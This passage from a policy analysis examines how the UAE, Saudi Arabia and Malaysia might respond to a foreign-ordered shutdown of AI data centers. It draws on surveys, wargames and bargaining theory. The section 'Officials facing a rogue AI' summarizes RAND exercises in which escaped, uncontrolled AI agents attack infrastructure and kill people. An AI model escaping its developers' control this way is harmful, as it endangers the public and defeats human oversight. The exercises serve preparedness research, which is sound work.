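None of those experiments concerned computing that a country rents from abroad. Heering and Voeten (2025) come closer in *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*. They asked Germans to judge proposed data centers that differed in several features at once, so that they could estimate the effect of each feature. People strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and this effect was large even compared with that of a substantial rise in electricity prices. However, reminding people of digital sovereignty only marginally increased their support for building more data centers.

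A poll from April 2026 seems to contradict this. YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2026) covers more than 5,000 people in five European samples, who named up to two things that mattered most when they chose a technology provider. Between 4 and 14 percent named a headquarters in the EU or an allied country, while 40 percent or more in every sample named price. The poll was apparently for BSA, a software lobby whose members would welcome this result. It also asked about services that people choose for themselves, such as email and cloud storage, not about who should run a large plant in their country. The fieldwork ended two months before Washington cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models.

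In *Digital Sovereignty*, a survey by the German economic institute ZEW, more than one in three German information companies reported relying heavily on non-European providers of generative AI, up six percentage points since 2024. A dislike of foreign operators may therefore have little effect on what a country buys until something forces a choice.

A shutdown could also damage suppliers that had nothing to do with it. Cheng (2026) analysed social media posts, probably in China, and found that grievances over sanctions on a domestic hardware company had affected opinions of a foreign AI system. In a survey experiment, messages that presented technology as a contest between nations made people feel less positive about the foreign system. If Oracle shut down its cloud in Abu Dhabi on American orders, Microsoft's customers there might trust Microsoft less.

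### From voters to rulers

Malaysia holds competitive elections, so its politicians have reason to care whether voters are angry. In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, a ruler and a few relatives and advisers would decide the response. Roughly nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners with no vote and little political influence, so even a perfect survey of people who lost their banking app would miss almost everyone with influence over the decision.

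Some of the findings may carry over anyway. Rulers can feel cheated or publicly humiliated like anyone else, and they worry about looking weak to their citizens. The Chinese and Russian results show that people outside democracies also resent foreign pressure.

But in a monarchy, public anger is more likely to follow the government's decision than to cause it. Liou, in a dissertation on sanctions, gave citizens of targeted countries competing accounts from the sanctioning country and their own government. They tended to turn against human rights values, and an important reason was that they saw the sanctioning country as a threat. After a shutdown, a Gulf government with firm influence over the local press could encourage that sense of threat or describe the shutdown as technical maintenance. Its leaders would also know about matters that survey respondents do not weigh, such as the next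 chip shipment awaiting approval in Washington.

The experiments are therefore stronger evidence of which facts could make a shutdown more or less offensive than of how large each fact's effect would be. They are also stronger evidence about Malaysia than about the Gulf.

### Officials facing a rogue AI

RAND has run the largest known series of exercises on AI emergencies. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025 and said the aim was to prepare for emergencies, not to predict them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as the national security adviser.

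In the exercise's scenario, a cyberattack of unknown origin hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, while similar attacks were under way around the world. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread through networks everywhere.

Of the 50 players in the four groups, 17 were current or former US officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Their choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. They wanted to deter China in places like the Taiwan Strait if it had attacked, but wanted its help to lock down networks if an AI had escaped, and they could hardly do both. They also looked for "no-regret" steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. Because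 they were unsure whether more attacks would follow, they favored more aggressive prevention, even when it would be disruptive.

This result is worrying for a host state because American officials could decide to isolate a data center in Johor before they knew who was behind an attack, and consider it a step nobody would regret. All the roles were American, so no player had to answer for harm in the host state, such as a Malaysian hospital losing its records. In every run, the players said that the response needed international cooperation and that they would struggle to arrange it in time. They asked for plans and diplomatic channels to be set up beforehand, including a back channel to China. Smith and colleagues do not report a request for channels to host states in particular.

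Other Washington exercises have similar participants. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes one in which players had ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control over an AI system.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own state had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so restraining the company meant admitting a failure and hurting a national asset. Then a rival published an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the cabinets lost the leverage they had over the first developer.

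Officials in the exercises spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis. They had no independent way to measure the danger and depended on the developer's account of it. A host cabinet would probably have the same trouble, with less power to compel a foreign developer to share information. The exercises don't show whether these officials would have accepted a foreign government's order to switch the model off, because they had authority over its developer themselves.

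### Rehearsals with host-state officials

Some officials of likely host states have practised responding to a loss of foreign computing, though not a deliberate cutoff. Mondo Visione's *First Cloud Resilience Crisis Management Exercise By APAC Financial Regulators* (2024) describes an exercise on 6 November 2024 that simulated a severe cloud failure disrupting finance across the Asia-Pacific region. Malaysia's central bank and seven other financial authorities took part, along with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They compared their plans for such an incident and identified ways regulators might intervene.

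The organisers reported that the exercise showed the value of close cooperation, as one would expect when the companies want the service back as much as the regulators do. A company that had stopped the service on purpose and would not say when it would return would be harder to work with, but the Malaysian officials have at least met the people they would need to call.

Southeast Asian governments also rehearse cross-border cyber incidents, as the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CERTs from ASEAN Member States Gather in Singapore for the First Time* describes. In an April 2025 war game in Singapore, about 40 participants and observers, including serving and retired officials from the region, worked through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that had trapped up to a million Southeast Asians (Taipei Times, 2025). Some players considered acting together through ASEAN, the regional bloc, while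 others went straight to the mock American, Chinese and Japanese delegations to negotiate safe routes for foreign nationals. After a shutdown, Malaysia could face the same choice between acting through ASEAN and negotiating alone, and a private deal for its hospitals might come faster than a joint protest.

No comparable public exercise with Gulf officials is known. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* mentions unnamed international partners among the participants in the simulations, which now number in the hundreds, so a host government may have taken part in private.

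Exercises like these are useful for learning what people under pressure forget, ask for and argue about, but they provide weak evidence about causes. RAND's four groups played nearly the same scenario, so the results don't show what they would have done if, for example, the infected machines had been in an allied country.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could test the host's reaction fairly directly. Officials and citizens in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia would read that an American cloud company had stopped the machines in their country that serve a ministry, a group of hospitals and a bank. Four facts would vary at random:

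- **Actor:** the company decided by itself, or the US government ordered it to act.
- **Prior consent:** the host government had signed an agreement allowing emergency shutdowns, or it had not.
- **Stated danger:** an AI model is already attacking hospitals in several countries, or experts fear that it might escape its developer's control.
- **Length:** the company expects the outage to last one day, or thirty.

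This makes 16 versions. Everything else has to stay the same, including the services lost and the evidence offered. Each version must also state all four facts, because a reader told only that Washington gave the order may assume the danger was serious. Tomz and Weeks published the full text of their scenarios, which offers a model for the wording.

Respondents would then judge several steps separately: accepting the shutdown, sending a private note, protesting in public, freezing payments, taking control of the site, and moving to another supplier within a year.

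| Expectation | Result it predicts | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts object most to foreign state power | More protest and retaliation when Washington gave the order | No difference between company and government |
| Prior consent makes a shutdown acceptable | Less protest and retaliation with an agreement | An agreement makes no difference, or people feel more betrayed |
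| A serious danger excuses the harm | More acceptance when an attack is under way | Equal anger over an attack and a forecast |
| Longer outages drive hosts to other suppliers | More support for moving after thirty days than after one | One day is enough to make most people want to move |
| Dependent hosts stay quiet and hedge | Little retaliation in any version, but wide support for another supplier | Retaliation jumps in the harshest version |

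These expectations can hold together. Danger and length may also interact, for instance if an attack excuses a day's outage but not a month's.

A survey experiment needs many participants to detect small effects. With 2,000 citizens of one country, 1,000 would read each version of any single fact. If about half of them favoured a given step, the researchers would have a four in five chance of detecting a true difference of about 6 percentage points. An interaction would have to be about 12 points to be detected as reliably. With 200 officials, the effect of a single fact would have to be about 20 points, though researchers could detect smaller effects by having each official read several versions.

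Finding 200 suitable officials would be difficult, especially in the Gulf, where serving officials might give the approved answer or decline to answer. Retired officials and managers at regulators, hospitals and state-owned companies would be easier to reach and might speak more freely if promised anonymity. Comparing their answers with those of citizens of the same country would also show how well surveys of the public can substitute for surveys of decision-makers.

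A larger project could turn the survey into a game, with randomly assigned versions of the scenario and teams acting as cabinets that have to agree on a response. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer 2023) used 580 players in a game about cyber operations and nuclear weapons, so a game of this size is feasible. With five people in each cabinet, 500 players would produce only 100 decisions. But the researchers would also hear the arguments behind each decision, such as a disagreement between a health minister who wants the machines back on by evening and a foreign minister who wants an apology first.

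## Bargaining theory: when a host would accept, protest, retaliate or change supplier

Until someone runs such an experiment, predicting a host's reaction means working out what it would gain and lose from each response. Economists and political scientists have studied similar bargains for about eighty years, mostly in trade and finance. Their theories may explain why a dependent state often gives way at first and then looks for another supplier.

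### Hirschman on unequal dependence

One of the main examples in the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is Nazi Germany's trade with the smaller countries of central and southeastern Europe. The trade mattered much more to them than to Germany, so Germany had little to lose by threatening to interrupt it. Hirschman thought this kind of power could grow out of ordinary trade between a large country and a small one, without anyone planning it. AI computing could work the same way. A cloud region in Abu Dhabi might bring in a tiny part of an American company's revenue while running most of a ministry's systems.

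Wagner (1988) argues in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* that the less dependent side does not automatically gain political influence, because it may already have used its stronger position to get a better price. Suppose a cloud service is worth $100 million a year to Saudi Arabia and the supplier charges $95 million. Saudi Arabia gains only $5 million a year from the deal, so it would give up the service rather than make a political concession it valued at more than that. The supplier could gain more influence by lowering the price, but it would lose revenue by doing so.

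The objection is weaker when the service stops suddenly. A hospital that loses its records in the morning would pay far more to get them back that day than its yearly contract suggests. Wagner makes a similar point about oil, where an interruption can give a foreign seller more bargaining power than its market position implies. Impatience weakens a bargainer, but the supplier may be impatient too. If it needs the local police to cut power to a building within the hour, it has to ask the host for help.

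In his 1978 article *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman argued a point he had come to think his book left out, that a small country pays more attention to an unequal relationship than the large one does and works harder to escape it.

### Farrell and Newman on network hubs

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) look at whole networks instead of pairs of countries. Businesses tend to connect where others have already connected, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, had about 500 member firms in 22 countries in 1977. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

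A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Remote disabling is an example of the chokepoint effect. The state also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. In 2019, Farrell and Newman judged that the United States lacked the institutions to make its internet companies cut other countries off. The June 2026 order to Anthropic suggests that export controls now partly serve that purpose, at least for AI models.

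The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected rival hubs to appear and the inequalities to shrink over time. Farrell and Newman reply that a challenger has to persuade many users to move at once, so an established hub is hard to displace in the short to medium term. For a host state, the disagreement is largely about timing, because no rival could take over a ministry's cloud systems on the first day of a shutdown, but one might within five years.

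Farrell and Newman accept that states stay in a network only while they gain more from it than they lose. Woodward and Rogoyski give satellite navigation as a precedent. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Europe could afford to build its own system, but the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia would have to buy most of an alternative to American AI computing from someone else.

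### Drezner on allies and rivals

Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) explains why economic pressure often works better on friends than on enemies. A government under pressure weighs the harm from losing trade against the harm from giving way. Giving way to a rival does more harm, because the rival may exploit both the concession and the resulting reputation for weakness in the next dispute. A government pressured by an ally expects fewer disputes and cares more about getting the trade back.

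UN sanctions cost Iraq roughly half its pre-war national product after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but it still refused to leave. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over new housing in the occupied territories. Israel's prime minister refused to give in and lost the next election, and his successor froze the building of new settlements. In the book's case studies, allies also tended to give way quietly. South Korea, for example, declined to comment on American pressure over its nuclear programme in the 1970s. If the Gulf states followed this pattern, outsiders might see almost no reaction to a shutdown even if the host government had made large concessions.

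Drezner's model treats each side's expectation of future conflict as fixed, but a shutdown could make the UAE expect more conflict with Washington, and the friendship might not survive. Drezner acknowledges this weakness in his book. States in his data rarely changed sides after an ally put pressure on them. However, Russia alienated several of its partners in the 1990s by exploiting its economic leverage over them. One shutdown would therefore probably not end a partnership, but repeated shutdowns could.

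The theory also doesn't cover every shutdown. Drezner defines economic coercion as disrupting exchange, or threatening to, unless the target meets a stated political demand. An emergency shutdown may come with no demand, so the host would have nothing to concede and could only wait, object or make other arrangements. If American officials then refused to restore the service until the host removed its Chinese equipment, the shutdown would become coercion, and a friendly host would be more likely to comply than a hostile one.

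### The host's four options

| Option | What the host does | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept quietly | Says little and asks privately for the service back | Keeps the supplier's goodwill and its place in the queue for chips | Local users bear the loss, and the supplier learns that a shutdown is cheap |
| Protest and negotiate | Objects formally or in public while holding talks | May get faster restoration, compensation or a promise of notice | Advertises its dependence and may annoy the supplier |
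| Retaliate | Withholds power, permits, payments or the machines | Hurts the supplier and has something to trade | May prolong the outage, scare off investors and break the law |
| Hedge or change supplier | Builds a backup or buys elsewhere | Loses less next time | Costs money, may mean a worse service and does nothing for today's outage |

A government can combine these responses, for example by accepting a shutoff quietly and ordering a backup a month later. Governments protest and retaliate mainly to restore the service or deter another shutoff, and they hedge to reduce the harm if one happens anyway.

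Retaliation works only if the host can take away something the supplier still wants. Cutting the power to machines that the supplier has already stopped achieves very little. Suppose that, at the example site of 50,000 chips, the cloud firms stopped the 12,000 that serve local customers and kept 28,000 running for themselves. The host could then threaten the 28,000. If the firms had stopped everything, the host could only refuse to let the machines leave, which would hurt the owners more slowly.

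Retaliation could also either shorten or prolong the outage. Suppose an outage costs the host $5 million a day and would end after 18 days if the host did nothing. Seizing the site might frighten the supplier into restoring service after 8 days, or it might start a dispute that extends the outage to 40. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average outage is 24 days, which costs the host $30 million more than waiting. Seizure would need about a 69 percent chance of success just to match waiting, and legal costs and lost investment would raise that threshold.

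### When a backup is worth its price

The same invented figures show when hedging pays. An 18-day outage, the length of the June 2026 controls, would cost $5 million a day × 18 days = $90 million. Suppose a backup that would prevent the whole loss costs $20 million a year.

If a backup costs $20 million a year and would prevent a $90 million loss in such an outage, whether it is worth buying depends on how likely the host thinks the outage is. The expected yearly loss is $9 million at a 10 percent chance, which is less than the backup costs, and $22.5 million at 25 percent, which is more. The break-even chance is the yearly cost of the backup divided by the loss it prevents, or $20 million ÷ $90 million, which is about 22 percent.

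A modest system need not be prohibitively expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestically controlled machines able to run capable models for government and critical services would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. A $100 million system that lasted five years would cost $20 million a year, ignoring running costs.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even point a long way:

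| Assumption | Calculation ($ million) | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 20 ÷ 90 | 22% |
| Owning a national system brings prestige worth $5 million a year | 15 ÷ 90 | 17% |
| The backup puts American security support at risk | 40 ÷ 90 | 44% |
| The next outage would last 40 days | 20 ÷ 200 | 10% |
| The backup prevents only 60 percent of the loss | 20 ÷ 54 | 37% |

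The figure for security support assumes that the host values American protection at $2 billion and that buying the backup adds a 1 percent chance each year of losing that protection, which adds $20 million to the yearly cost. Chinese machines might bring this extra cost. A government cluster of American chips probably would not, although a US order could affect that cluster too.

A shutdown can also make the host fear another and raise its estimate of the risk. A government that thought the yearly chance was 10 percent might think it was 30 percent after the first shutdown. Its expected yearly loss would then be $27 million, and the backup would pay for itself even though its price had not changed. The $90 million already lost should affect the decision only through what the host learned from the shutdown about future risk. The International Criminal Court's move away from Microsoft's office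 software fits this pattern.

The 60 percent figure allows for the possibility that a fallback is worse than the service it replaces. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government assessment from July 2026 of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The gap might hardly matter for drafting letters or sorting patient records. Woodward and Rogoyski also report that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open models, so they advise dependent states to keep their own copies of the weights, along with machines to run them.

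### Whether the host believes the emergency

A host could have good reasons to welcome a shutdown. An uncontrolled model might be attacking the host's hospitals, and the developer may be the only one able to find every running copy. If the model were attacking other countries from a data center in Johor, the Malaysian government would also want the attacks to stop before those countries blamed Malaysia or acted on their own. In a war, a government might be glad to have machines shut down if the enemy had named them as a target.

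The strength of these reasons depends on where the harm would fall. If leaving the machines on would cause $1 billion of damage inside the host state, a shutdown that costs the host $90 million is worth accepting if the host thinks there is at least a 9 percent chance that the danger is real. If most of the victims were abroad and the damage at home were only $100 million, the host would have to be 90 percent sure, unless it also cared about the foreign victims or its reputation with their governments. Both thresholds apply only if the shutdown would stop the harm.

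The host would also have reasons for doubt, mainly because the supplier knows more and may have other motives. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI companies gain attention and investment by announcing how dangerous their models are, and that governments can use access to AI to pressure other states into compliance. After President Trump's threat in November 2026 to tax American data centers abroad, a host might suspect that an emergency was a pretext for moving computing back to the United States. If the emergency was a wave of cyberattacks, the shutdown might also take away AI tools that the host's defenders were using, while the attackers kept theirs.

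A host with no access to secret evidence could still look at what the supplier does:

- **Does the same model keep running in the United States?** A company that gives up its revenue at home probably believes in the danger. The June 2026 withdrawal was weaker evidence than it looked, because Anthropic cut off Americans only for practical reasons.
- **Does the shutdown match the danger?** Stopping one model on 10,000 chips is easier to believe than stopping every government account in the country.
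- **Has anyone attached a demand?** A request for an unrelated trade concession would badly damage the claim of an emergency.

The supplier can make itself more credible by letting the host's engineers see the logs or by asking the host to cut the power. Either step would also give the host government something to tell its public.

### What to expect from the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia

The expectations below are inferences from these theories, the hosts' known agreements and the earlier cut-offs. They assume a shutdown of days or a few weeks, ordered or openly backed by Washington, in response to a plausible but unproven emergency. In the first scenario, the supplier disables only machines owned by its own firms. In the second, it disables machines owned by a local company. Today, that would require an operator's access or a software licence.

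| Host | Whose machines stop | Expected reaction | Fact that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | American firms' | Accepts quietly and asks Washington for an explanation | The same machines run Emirati banks or ministries |
| UAE | G42's | Protests firmly in private, seeks written limits and builds up government-owned chips | It had secretly agreed to such a shutdown |
| Saudi Arabia | American firms' | Accepts quietly, then shifts more work to Humain | The machines run essential Saudi services |
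| Saudi Arabia | Humain's | Protests, probably in public, but leaves American sites alone | Washington has already refused to sell Humain more chips |
| Malaysia | American firms' | Asks publicly for an explanation and negotiates | Hospitals or banks lose service for more than a day or two |
| Malaysia | YTL's | Protests publicly and looks for other suppliers, including Chinese ones | The machines were breaking Malaysian law |

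The UAE has the most to lose from a quarrel, because it relies on the United States for security as well as chips. Switching off a site that American companies use for themselves may also disrupt few local services. Stopping G42's machines would be a much greater insult, since the company gave up Chinese equipment to win American trust. The UAE could respond by delaying some of its promised investment in American data centers, which it could present as a commercial decision. Its easiest hedge would be to buy more chips for its own ministries and armed forces, which would keep it on American technology.

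Saudi Arabia has more reason to object publicly if Humain's machines stop, because silence about a "sovereign asset" could look weak at home. But Humain still needs American approval for most of the chips it wants, which gives the government a reason to go no further than protest. That reason would be much weaker if Washington had already turned the company down. Public protest is the least certain prediction in the table, since the government could instead keep the outage out of the local press.

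Malaysia is harder to place in Drezner's scheme because it is neither a close ally nor a rival of the United States. Its ministers would face questions in parliament, so they would struggle to stay silent. A cut-off would also give them a defensible reason to revisit the Huawei project they disowned in 2025. But if the machines had been involved in attacks on other countries or breaches of export rules, the government might prefer to send its own police to the site and announce the shutdown as a Malaysian law enforcement action.
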